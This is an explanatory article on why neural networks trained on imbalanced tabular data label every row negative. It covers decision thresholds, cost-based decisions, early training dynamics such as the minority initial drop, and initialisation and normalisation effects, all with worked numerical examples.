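# Neural networks that predict only the majority class on imbalanced tabular data

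## What is a majority-class solution, and when is it the right answer?

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column is one feature of that case, such as age or income. Many prediction tasks on tables concern a rare outcome. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) lists fraud detection, medical diagnosis and fault diagnosis among the common uses, and notes that the rare cases in them are often the critical ones.

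A table has class imbalance when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The rare outcome is the positive or minority class, labeled 1, and the common outcome is the negative or majority class, labeled 0. The prevalence (π) is the share of rows that are positive. Some researchers instead quote the imbalance ratio, the number of negative rows for each positive one. *CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 73 real tables, classes a ratio from 10 to 50 as high and above 50 as extreme.

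A neural network for such a table takes the features of a row as numbers, combines them through layers of adjustable weights, and puts out a single number between 0 and 1. That number is the row's score, an estimate of the probability that the row is positive. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a row with score s, the loss is

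−log(s) if the row is positive, and −log(1 − s) if it is negative.

A positive row with a score of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total cross-entropy loss, while one with a score of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Over many rows, the average loss is lowest when each score equals the row's true probability, meaning the share of positives among all cases with the same features. Cross-entropy training therefore produces probability estimates rather than yes-or-no answers.

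The predicted classes come from a second step, in which software compares each score with a decision threshold and labels the row positive if the score is higher. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, illustrates the two steps with a weather example. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. The default threshold in scikit-learn is 0.5, which may not suit the task, according to the library's documentation.

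A majority-class solution is a trained model that labels every row, or nearly every row, negative. Its accuracy, the share of rows it labels correctly, can be very high. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) uses a table of online bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, and points out that a model that labels every application "not fraud" is almost 99% accurate. In general, always predicting the negative class gives an accuracy of 1 − π, where π is the share of positive rows. This accuracy is called the majority baseline. A model's lift is its accuracy minus this baseline, so a model that labels every row negative has a lift of zero.

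A network that has learned nothing and a network with perfect probabilities can both label every row negative, so a model that predicts only the majority class has not necessarily failed.

### An example with 10,000 people

An example table has 10,000 people, of whom 300 are positive. The prevalence is 3%, and there are about 32 negatives for each positive. *CLIMB* classes this ratio as high imbalance. Group A has 6,000 of the people, including 240 positives, and group B has the other 4,000, including 60 positives.

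Model M0 labels everyone negative. It is right about 9,700 people and wrong about 300, so its accuracy is 97%. Model M1 finds 144 of the positives in group A and 30 in group B, and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives in each group.

A confusion matrix summarizes results like these by counting four kinds of row: true positives (positive rows that the model labels positive), false negatives (positive rows that it misses), false positives (negative rows that it flags, or false alarms) and true negatives. The counts for M1 are as follows.

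| Model M1 | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| True positives | 144 | 30 | 174 |
| False negatives | 96 | 30 | 126 |
| False positives | 288 | 197 | 485 |
| True negatives | 5,472 | 3,743 | 9,215 |
| Recall | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Recall is the share of positives that a model finds, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. M1 flags 659 people, a predicted-positive rate of 6.6%. Of those, 174 are positive, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are positive, is 26%. M1 labels 9,389 people correctly, for an accuracy of 93.9%, which is about three points below M0's, although M0 finds none of the positives.

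The reason lies in how accuracy weighs the two kinds of error. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, split the overall error rate into two parts, one for each class. In the terms of the example,

error rate = π × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

M1's error rate is 0.03 × 0.42 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 0.061. Missing 42% of the positives adds only 1.3 points of error, while flagging 5% of the negatives adds 4.9. At this prevalence, a one-point increase in the false positive rate cancels out a 32-point gain in recall. M1 would need a false positive rate below 1.8% to beat M0 on accuracy while finding the same 174 people.

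The example is close to real data. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of synthetic tables that imitate a bank's records of account applications. In the base version, fraud makes up 0.9% of applications from people aged 50 or under and 1.8% of those from people over 50. The researchers set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate because clients in fraud detection typically impose that limit. Legitimate customers who are wrongly flagged may take their business elsewhere.

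Other metrics rank M0 and M1 differently, and M0 scores perfectly on several fairness metrics because it flags nobody in either group. A trained network can come to behave like M0 in two quite different ways.

### Two networks with the same labels

The scores below are invented, but they show the difference. Two networks score the same six people.

| Person | True label | Constant-score network | Below-threshold network |
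|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.030 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Positive | 0.029 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Negative | 0.031 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.030 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Negative | 0.030 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Negative | 0.029 | 0.004 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both networks label all six people negative. Anyone who saw only the labels could not tell the networks apart.

The first network is a constant-score solution. It gives nearly the same score to everyone, and the small differences are unrelated to who is positive. The scores are close to 0.03 because that is the prevalence, π. If a network gives every row the same score s, its average cross-entropy loss is −π log(s) − (1 − π) log(1 − s), which is lowest when s equals π. A network that ignores its features can therefore lower its loss by matching the prevalence, but it can lower the loss further only by using the features. Changing the threshold doesn't help,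 because a threshold of 0.028 flags all six people, 0.032 flags none, and anything in between separates them by noise.

Constant-score solutions are older than modern neural networks. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes them in decision trees, which sort rows by a series of questions about their features. When all classes but one are rare, the tree-building program C4.5 often prunes away every question and leaves a single node that assigns every row to the common class. Elkan calls such a tree useless for decisions if missing a rare case is a serious error.

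The second network in the table is a below-threshold solution. Its scores help separate positives from negatives, but none reaches 0.5. One way to measure this separation is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive row has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The six people form eight pairs of one positive and one negative, and the second network ranks seven of the eight correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. A threshold of 0.1 would flag persons 1, 2 and 3, catching both positives with one false alarm.

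In *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026) trained several models on Home Credit, a table of about 307,000 loan applications in which roughly 8% of applicants defaulted. At its default settings, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 91.9% accuracy but flagged 0.0% of the defaulters. Its AUC was 0.719, meaning that it scored a defaulter above a non-defaulter about 72% of the time, but no defaulter's score was high enough to produce a flag. LightGBM, a similar method, had an AUC of 0.713 and also flagged 0.0% of the defaulters.

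Tanna and colleagues describe this as a collapse to the majority class, and write that these models give essentially no information about default risk beyond predicting the majority. This is true only of the predicted labels. The AUC figures they report show that the scores are informative, and a lender who ranked applicants by XGBoost's score would learn a good deal about who was likely to default.

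Neural networks can show the same pattern as XGBoost. In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes labelled rows from a new table as input and scores other rows without updating its weights. Given 25 labelled rows from a table of chess endgames, 10% of them positive, the network missed about 80% of positives at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 brought its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, close to the best possible with the same scores.

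### Why a perfect model can label everyone negative

It would be natural to think that better probabilities would cure a below-threshold network. Often they would not. Suppose that a model's scores are exactly right, so that a row's score is its true probability p. A positive label for that row is correct with probability p, and a negative label is correct with probability 1 − p. Changing the label from negative to positive changes the expected number of correct labels by

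p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is above zero only when p is above 0.5. Accuracy is just the average of these results over all rows. The rule that maximises it is therefore to label a row positive when its true probability exceeds 0.5 and negative otherwise, a result that Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, describe as a cornerstone of the theory of classification. If no row's true probability exceeds 0.5, the most accurate rule is to label everyone negative. More training cannot change this, because the model is already perfect.

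To see this with numbers, suppose that the features in the running example sort the 10,000 people into three levels of risk:

- 500 people with a true probability of 0.34, who include 170 positives on average
- 1,500 people with a true probability of 0.06, who include 90
- 8,000 people with a true probability of 0.005, who include 40

A model with these scores has learned everything about the label that can be predicted from the features. It can identify the 5% of people who include more than half of the positives. But flagging those 500 people would correct 170 labels and make 330 others wrong, lowering accuracy from 97% to 95.4%. At a threshold of 0.5, the perfect model gives the same labels as M0.

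This situation is common where the features give only partial information about the outcome. Singh and Khim study an extreme form of it called Uniform Class Imbalance, in which positives are rare whatever the features are. Formally, the highest true probability of being positive for any row shrinks towards zero as the table grows. They give rare-disease diagnosis and fraud detection as examples, and observe that classifiers there are often used to flag rows of relatively high risk for someone to investigate. No model can be justifiably confident that a row in such a table is positive.

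Other tables with exactly the same prevalence are much easier. Singh and Khim compare two artificial cases, each with a single feature x that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Filling in their formulas so that the prevalence is 3% gives the following:

- In the first table, a row's true probability is 0.06 × (1 − x). It never exceeds 0.06, so labelling everyone negative is the most accurate rule, at 97%.
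- In the second table, the true probability is 1 − x/0.06 for rows with x below 0.06, and zero for all the others. Rows with x below 0.03 are more likely positive than negative, and flagging them raises accuracy to 98.5%.

Labeling every row negative is the most accurate rule for the first table but not for the second. The two tables have the same prevalence and imbalance ratio, so neither number is enough to determine whether a majority-class solution is a mistake. That depends on how high the true probabilities go, which in turn depends on the features. The rule of thumb from Tanna and colleagues, that classifiers at a 0.5 threshold collapse once the minority share falls below roughly 10%, is therefore too simple.

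In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the outcome is difficult to predict from the table or the model is poor. If a network's highest score is 0.3, its scores may be accurate for a noisy outcome, or it may have missed a pattern that would have pushed some rows above 0.5.

### What a missed positive costs

The 0.5 threshold follows from the goal of maximising accuracy, which treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. People seldom want that when the positives are patients with a disease or fraudulent accounts. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the 0.5 threshold for this reason, since it is optimal for a kind of loss that does not suit imbalanced problems.

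Elkan's alternative is to choose, for each row, the label with the lowest expected cost. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct labels cost nothing. For a row with true probability p:

- a positive label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP
- a negative label is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN

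The positive label is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN. Solving for p gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the cost-based threshold, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives in the same form. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so anyone who keeps that default in effect assumes that a missed positive is no worse than a false alarm. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so neither has to be expressed in money.

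Suppose that a missed positive is as bad as 20 false alarms. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 20), or about 0.048. In the population with three levels of risk, the perfect model should now flag everyone at 0.34 or 0.06, but not the other 8,000. The table below compares the possible rules and M1 from the running example, with errors measured in units of one false alarm.

| Rule | Missed positives | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
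|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody (M0) | 300 | 0 | 97.0% | 6,000 |
| Flag those at 0.34 | 130 | 330 | 95.4% | 2,930 |
| Flag those at 0.34 and 0.06 | 40 | 1,740 | 82.2% | 2,540 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 9,700 | 3.0% | 9,700 |
| M1 | 126 | 485 | 93.9% | 3,005 |

The rule with the lowest loss is right about 15 percentage points less often than M0, but its loss is less than half as large. Most of the people it flags are negative, since each person with a 0.06 probability of being positive has a 94% chance of being a false alarm. Flagging them is still worthwhile because a 6% chance of avoiding a loss of 20 is worth 1.2 on average, while the expected loss from a false alarm is 0.94. M1 also has about half the loss of M0, despite its lower accuracy.

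Costs can also differ from row to row. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card transactions. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance to the customer, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. To maximize expected value, the bank should refuse a $20 transaction if the probability of fraud is above about 0.34, and a $1,000 transaction if it is above about 0.04. If the probability is 0.1 for both, the bank should approve the $20 transaction and refuse the $1,000 one, even though both are probably legitimate.

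By the same arithmetic, labelling everyone negative is the right answer whenever no row's true probability exceeds the cost-based threshold. In the population above, the highest probability is 0.34, so flagging nobody is the best policy as long as a missed positive does less than about 1.9 times the harm of a false alarm. Elkan also describes a limiting case. If finding a positive is no better than missing it, and false alarms do some harm, labelling everyone negative is best whatever the probabilities are. Screening for a condition that no one can treat might be an example.

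One practical difficulty with the cost-based threshold is that people may not know the costs. Feng and colleagues note that experts often cannot supply them, and that putting a price on a missed diagnosis can seem immoral. One workaround they mention is to set the cost ratio equal to the imbalance ratio. This puts the threshold at the prevalence, which is the correction that McDowell and colleagues apply to TabPFN. This choice is not neutral, because in the running example it treats one missed positive as being as bad as 32 false alarms. Another approach is to limit one kind of error and minimise the other, as Jesus and colleagues do with their 5% false positive rate.

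The other difficulty is that the formula needs scores that are accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 20% of the rows with a score of 0.2 are positive. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that scores that only rank the rows are not enough for the cost-based threshold. If every score in a table were half its correct value, the ranking would be unchanged, but a person whose true probability is 0.06 would score 0.03 and be missed by a threshold of 0.048. For a model that ranks well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding a suitable threshold by experiment.

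Calibration also depends on the population. McDowell and colleagues report that TabPFN's scores become biased towards the majority class as its labelled rows become more imbalanced, but their test sets always contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. A row whose features are equally common in both classes has a 0.1 probability of being positive in a population where 10% are positive, and 0.5 in a balanced one. A network that correctly gave it 0.1 after seeing labelled rows from the first population would look biased on a balanced test set. At least some of the bias they measured is probably of this kind, and would not appear on new data with the same class proportions as the labelled rows.

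### When a majority-class solution is degenerate

Researchers often use words such as "degenerate" and "collapse" for any model that predicts only the common class. For example, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) write in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* that under extreme imbalance models "may degenerate into trivial majority predictors". The word "degenerate" fits a model that ignores informative features, or one that uses its features well but has a decision rule that does not match the costs of the errors. A model that labels every row negative because no row's risk is high enough to justify a flag is not degenerate in either sense and does not need to be fixed.

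A fix for one fault may do nothing for the other. When the decision rule is at fault, the natural fix is to move the threshold and leave the network unchanged. McDowell and colleagues did this for TabPFN on 11 tables, averaging over several table sizes and prevalences. On a table of bank marketing calls, balanced accuracy rose from 0.664 to 0.808. On numerai28.6, a table of stock-market data, it went from 0.500, which M0 would also get, to 0.504. Moving the threshold had almost no effect there because the scores barely distinguished the classes.

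If a network gives every row the same score, no threshold can separate the classes, so the fix has to be a change to the training or more informative features. Studies disagree somewhat about which changes help. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found that resampling, which evens out the classes in the training data, did not improve AUC across ten clinical tables. They cite earlier simulations which concluded that imbalance is not inherently a problem. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), a study of 45 tasks, recommends routinely choosing the threshold on held-out data, but also finds resampling well worth trying for neural networks in particular. If the features contain no information about the outcome, neither resampling nor choosing a different threshold will help. A constant score equal to the prevalence is then the correct estimate for every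 row, and only new features could improve on it.

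## Why does a network learn the majority class first?

Most networks trained on imbalanced data, including many that later learn to find the positives, start predicting only the majority class within the first few steps of training. This happens because of the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and when 97% of the rows are negative, they dominate that average.

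### The first steps at 3% prevalence

The last layer of a network computes a number z for each row and turns it into a score s:

z = w·h + b, and s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of the row's features after the earlier layers have transformed them, and w contains one weight for each transformed feature. The output bias b is an adjustable number that is the same for every row. The value z is the log-odds that the row is positive, so z = 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a negative z gives a score below 0.5.

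With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of a row's loss with respect to z is s − y, where y is the row's label (1 or 0). Gradient descent therefore changes the output bias in proportion to the average of y − s over all rows. Suppose that a network for the running example, in which 3% of people are positive, starts with w and b at zero. Every score is then 0.5, and the two classes affect the bias as follows:

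- the positives push it up with a weight of 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015
- the negatives push it down with a weight of 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485

The net push is 0.47 downwards. After one step, every score is slightly below 0.5, so the network labels everyone negative and is 97% accurate.

The bias keeps falling until the two pushes cancel. If every score equals s, the positives push up with π(1 − s) and the negatives push down with (1 − π)s, and these are equal when s = π. The bias at that point is

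b = log(π / (1 − π)) = log(0.03 / 0.97) = −3.48.

In this constant-score solution, every score equals the prevalence. If training changes only the bias, with a learning rate of 0.1, the scores fall to 0.1 after about 120 steps and to 0.05 after about 320.

The average loss falls by 81% along the way, from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss on a negative row falls from 0.69 to 0.03, but the loss on a positive row rises from 0.69 to 3.51, an increase that the average doesn't show.

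### How much gradient is left for the features

To improve on a constant score, the network has to change w. At the constant-score solution, gradient descent changes w in proportion to the average of (y − π)h. Let m₁ be the average of h among positives and m₀ its average among negatives. Positives make up a share π of the rows and each has y − π = 1 − π, so they contribute π(1 − π)m₁. Negatives make up a share 1 − π and each has y − π = −π, so they contribute −π(1 − π)m₀. The total is

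π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀).

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.0291 at a prevalence of 3% and 0.25 when the classes are balanced. So for the same difference between the class means, the gradient for the features is 8.6 times smaller on the imbalanced table.

The features have this disadvantage from the first step. If each feature is centred to average zero over the whole table, the formula holds whenever all the scores are equal, whatever their value. When every score is 0.5, the weight of a feature whose class means differ by 1 moves by 0.0291 for every 0.47 that the bias moves, or about a sixteenth as far. In a balanced table the bias does not move, because 0.5 is already the best constant score.

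Imbalance also means that a row needs stronger evidence to be labeled positive. By Bayes' rule, a row's true probability of being positive exceeds 0.5 at this prevalence only if its features are at least 32 times as common among positives as among negatives. In a balanced table, they only have to be more common among positives. After a network starts to use the features, its predicted probabilities will therefore usually all stay below 0.5 for a while before it labels any row positive. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 is zero until then, so a recall curve cannot show when the network began to learn from the features.

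### The constant solution as a stage of training

This calculation covers only the last layer. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied deeper networks in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest loss if a network ignores its input. For squared loss (the average squared difference between output and label), it is the average label, which is again the prevalence when labels are 0 and 1.

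Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep linear networks with bias terms first learn to predict the average output, under squared loss and certain symmetry conditions on the data. A linear network has no nonlinear steps between its layers, and it learns the strongest patterns connecting inputs to outputs first. A bias term acts like an extra feature that equals 1 in every row, which strengthens the pattern that all rows share, the average output.

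The output bias also learns faster because of its position in the network. The gradient for an early layer is multiplied by the weights of the later layers, so the early layer changes slowly if those weights start out small. The output bias has no layers after it, so it can change quickly from the start of training. Depth therefore further slows learning from the features relative to the bias.

Rubruck and colleagues found the same stage in nonlinear networks they trained on images. Early in training, the outputs moved close to the optimal constant solution and were nearly the same for every image. This happened even without bias terms, because ordinary images have a lot in common and the shared part can act as a bias. The constant stage disappeared when the researchers placed each class of handwritten digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes had no pixels in common.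 A table of uncentred positive columns, such as age and income, has a similar shared part. Centring the columns removes it but leaves the output bias in place.

These results also hold for balanced classes, where the constant solution is a score of 0.5, which favours neither label. Imbalance moves this constant below the threshold, so the network predicts the majority class during an ordinary early stage of training.

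### The minority initial drop

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, tracked the two classes separately during training. In one experiment they trained a small network to tell 30,000 photos of animals from 500 photos of vehicles, a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first pass through the training data, which was a single step of gradient descent, recall rose to 1 for animals and fell to 0 for vehicles. This fall, which they call the minority initial drop, was about as fast as in the calculation above. The network took about 2,200 steps to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.7 on test photos.

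Their explanation splits the gradient into two parts, g₁ from the positive rows and g₀ from the negative rows. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η(g₁ + g₀), where η is the step size. For a small step, the positives' contribution to the loss changes by about

−η|g₁|²(1 + C cos α).

Here α is the angle between g₁ and g₀, and C is the length of the negatives' gradient divided by the length of the positives', |g₀|/|g₁|. The positives' loss falls only if 1 + C cos α > 0, and the negatives' loss falls only if 1 + (1/C) cos α > 0.

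At the start of training, C for the positives is roughly the imbalance ratio, which is about 32 in the running example. Their loss therefore falls only if cos α is above −1/32, which means the angle α between the two gradients is below about 92 degrees. At larger angles, their loss rises. For the negatives, C is about 1/32, so their loss falls at any angle. The output bias is an extreme case because the two classes push it in exactly opposite directions.

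The positives' disadvantage fades as the loss on the negatives falls. At the constant-score solution, each positive row pushes on the bias with a weight of 0.97 and each negative row with a weight of 0.03. There are 32 times as many negatives, so the total pushes are equal. Francazi and colleagues therefore argue that the ratio C, rather than the imbalance ratio, governs learning. The imbalance ratio is a reasonable guide to C only at the beginning of training.

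### Giving both classes gradients of equal length

If the difference in length causes the drop, making the lengths equal should prevent it. Francazi and colleagues tested this with per-class normalised gradient descent, which divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding them:

change in weights = −η(g₀/|g₀| + g₁/|g₁|).

This effectively sets C to 1. The condition becomes 1 + cos α > 0, which fails only if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. When the condition holds, small enough steps reduce the loss of both classes.

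A one-layer network with one centred feature whose class means differ by 1 shows the effect. At 3% prevalence, the first step of ordinary gradient descent changes the bias 16 times as much as the feature's weight. With normalisation, the first step changes the feature's weight about 2.6 times as much as the bias.

On the animal and vehicle photos, normalisation removed the initial drop and cut the number of steps needed to reach 70% balanced accuracy from about 2,200 to 122. The best balanced accuracy on test photos also rose from 73.3% to 87.6%. The faster learning is strong evidence for the explanation, but the higher final accuracy is harder to interpret because the test set had equal numbers of each class. As with TabPFN in the balanced tests by McDowell and colleagues, lowering the threshold might have produced some of the 14-point gain without any change to training.

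Normalisation works less well with minibatches, the small random samples of rows that most training uses for each step. A minibatch of 100 people from the running example has three positives on average, and about one in 20 has none. A gradient estimated from three rows can point well away from the gradient for all 300 positives, and normalisation corrects only its length.

Francazi and colleagues calculate how much of a normalised minibatch gradient points in the right direction. For each class, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of rows of that class in the minibatch. In a minibatch of three positives and 97 negatives, the shortfall is about 32 times larger for the positives if variation within each class is similar. In an experiment with photos of trucks and cars at a ratio of 7 to 1, normalisation did not remove the minority initial drop. The drop disappeared when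 the researchers also compensated for the shortfall, or when they put equal numbers of each class in every minibatch, which is a form of resampling.

These experiments all used images, but the condition on C and α also applies to tabular data because its derivation assumes only that the loss is a smooth function of the weights. The step counts are specific to these experiments, since they depend on the data, the network and the step size.

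### Tables with overlapping and separate classes

In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two to six hidden layers on 30 imbalanced tables, with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. They recorded the loss and accuracy for each class. On every table, the network labelled at least 99% of the training negatives correctly within three epochs. On most tables, the loss on positives rose at first, and their training recall fell to zero before recovering. Networks trained on three balanced tables learned both classes at about the same rate.

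One highly imbalanced table, with only 22 positives among 2,225 records of network attacks, was a clear exception. The network learned both classes equally quickly and also did well on test rows. Mustapha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of overlap between the classes, which they measure with the silhouette coefficient. The coefficient compares a row's average distance to rows of its own class with its average distance to rows of the other class. It is near 1 when the classes are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The attack table scores 0.91, so distances within a class are roughly a tenth of those between classes.

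The gradient calculation shows why separation helps. Suppose that a one-layer network has a single feature, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that its class means differ by d. The feature's weight initially grows at a rate of π(1 − π)d, and each unit of weight moves the average log-odds of the two classes apart by d. The gap between the classes therefore opens at a rate of

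π(1 − π)d².

This is also the share of the feature's variance that lies between the classes rather than within them. It approaches 1 for well-separated classes at any prevalence. The table below gives this rate for several degrees of separation, in within-class standard deviations.

| Distance between class means | Rate, balanced classes | Rate, 3% positive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.03 | 7.1 |
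| 2 standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 10 standard deviations | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.3 |

Imbalance slows learning about sevenfold when the classes overlap heavily, but hardly at all when they are far apart. The initial drop in the positives' scores can also disappear. At 3% prevalence, the positives' average log-odds initially changes at a rate of −0.47, from the bias, plus 0.97 times the rate in the table. If the class means are more than about 5.7 standard deviations apart, this sum is positive and the positives' scores rise from the first step. With several features the rates add up, so no single feature has to separate the classes as well. In a deeper network, learning from the features starts more slowly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

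There is little experimental evidence for this exception. Only one of the 30 tables has a silhouette coefficient above 0.6, and it has only a few positive test rows. The derivation gives further reason to believe that imbalance does no harm to well-separated classes.

The number of positives also made a difference. Two of the tables, one of mammography results and one of *E. coli* proteins, have silhouette coefficients of about 0.45. The mammography table has around 260 positives among 11,183 rows, and its network avoided the early collapse. The *E. coli* table is slightly less imbalanced but has only seven positives among 281 rows, and its network did collapse early. Minibatch noise may explain the difference. The researchers set the minibatch size to between 1/32 and 1/100 of the table, so a typical minibatch contained a few positives for mammography and none for *E. coli*.

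### What would make the state permanent

This explains a delay in learning the minority class. If the class means differ, the gradient for the features at the constant-score solution is small but not zero, so gradient descent will eventually move away from that solution. Mustapha and colleagues' networks did so and ended up fitting nearly all the training rows of both classes. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué mention the minority initial drop soon after warning about trivial majority predictors, but a network needs some other condition besides the drop to keep predicting only the majority class permanently.

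One possibility is that training stops too early. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long a network stays on its first plateau, a period in which the loss barely changes. The time is proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of the average of yx, the label times the list of input features. For labels of 0 and 1 and centred features,

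Γ = π(1 − π)|m₁ − m₀|,

where m₁ and m₀ are now the class means of the input features. This is the same quantity as in the gradient calculation. For a fixed difference between the class means, the plateau should therefore last about 8.6 times longer at 3% prevalence than with balanced classes.

The theory assumes squared loss and small initial weights in some layers. With three such layers, making their initial weights ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the final model will lack anything the network has not learned when training stops. If training stops during the plateau, that includes whatever the network would have learned afterwards.

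The formula also fails when Γ is zero, which happens when the two classes have the same average on every feature. Suppose a rare disease occurs only in people with exactly one of two common, independent gene variants. Each variant alone is equally common among the sick and the healthy, so neither gives any initial signal. A linear network can never do better than a constant score on these two features, but a nonlinear network can once it has learned to combine them.

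*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) shows both outcomes on an artificial task. Each input contains a string of characters with K possible answers and a short code that determines which one is correct. Small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, first learned to spread their probability evenly over the K answers, ignoring the code. Their loss stayed on this plateau for hundreds or thousands of steps, then fell sharply to near zero. Linear networks never left the plateau.

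The plateau was a saddle, a region where the loss curves upwards in some directions and slopes gently down in others. Noisy training made the gentle directions harder to follow. Raising the learning rate, which sets the step size, lengthened the wait by up to 3.6 times, and at the highest rate the network failed to converge. The loss also tracked progress poorly, since the code began to affect the outputs about halfway through the wait. The data were strings rather than imbalanced tables, and Sahasrabudhe ran most settings only once, so the results are best read as an illustration of how a delay can become indefinite. The initial bias, batch size, optimiser and regularisation can also matter here.

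A network can learn to give rows different scores and still label them all negative. Even a perfect model does this when no row's true probability of being positive is above 0.5.

Finally, a network can learn to identify the positives in its training data and still miss most positives in new data. The networks in the study by Mustapha and colleagues eventually fitted almost every training positive, but their recall on test rows was generally much lower than their accuracy on negatives. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a network memorises its few positive examples without learning what they have in common.

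## Which training and design choices keep a network there?

Most networks stop predicting only the majority class if they train for long enough. A training or design choice can keep a network at this stage by lengthening the stage, by making the loss lowest when the network gives every row the same score, or by ending training too soon. Researchers have studied most of these choices on images and text, so how they work is better established than how much they matter for tabular data.

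### Untrained networks that favour one class

A network with random weights can give almost every row the same label before any training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) named this effect in *Initial Guessing Bias* and traced it to the network's design. They passed photos of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. Networks of one design usually labeled about half of the photos as dogs, while those of another design, which used ReLU activations, usually gave nearly all of the photos the same label.

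An activation is the nonlinear step after a layer. ReLU, one of the most common, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a table has many standardised columns and the network has one wide hidden layer, whose values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the activation. After ReLU, each hidden unit has an average of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. The last layer multiplies these values by random weights and adds them up, so the averages contribute the same amount to every row and push all rows towards the same label. In about a third of random starts, this push is strong enough to give at least three-quarters of the rows the same label. The tanh activation treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so its average stays at zero and there is no common push.

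Extra layers do not create the bias, but they amplify it when it is present. Uncentred inputs can also cause or strengthen it.

The class a network favours at the start depends on its random starting weights. In a table with 3% positives, a network that starts by favouring the positive class soon stops doing so. If every score is close to s, gradient descent lowers the output bias at a rate of s − 0.03, which is 0.67 for a starting score of 0.7 and 0.27 for 0.3. Both starts lead to the constant-score solution. A strong initial bias causes a more lasting problem by giving different rows very similar hidden features, which the network must make more distinct before it can separate the classes.

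In image experiments with balanced classes, networks that started with a stronger bias toward one class took longer to lose it. Francazi and colleagues suggest that the bias might help on imbalanced data, but they did not test this. It could help only if it favours the common class, and then it would improve early accuracy rather than the detection of positives.

Normalisation layers can remove the bias, depending on where they are. Batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the rows of a minibatch. Layer normalisation does the same over the hidden units of a single row. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2026) proves how each affects an untrained ReLU network with random inputs.

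| Type | Before the activation | After the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Mild bias, which does not grow with depth | Almost no bias |
| Layer normalisation | Bias that grows with depth | Almost no bias |

ReLU gives its outputs a positive average, which remains unless normalisation comes after ReLU. Even then, batch normalisation recentres every unit at each layer, so the resulting bias cannot build up. Layer normalisation averages over units whose shifts tend to cancel out, so it leaves each unit's shift in place.

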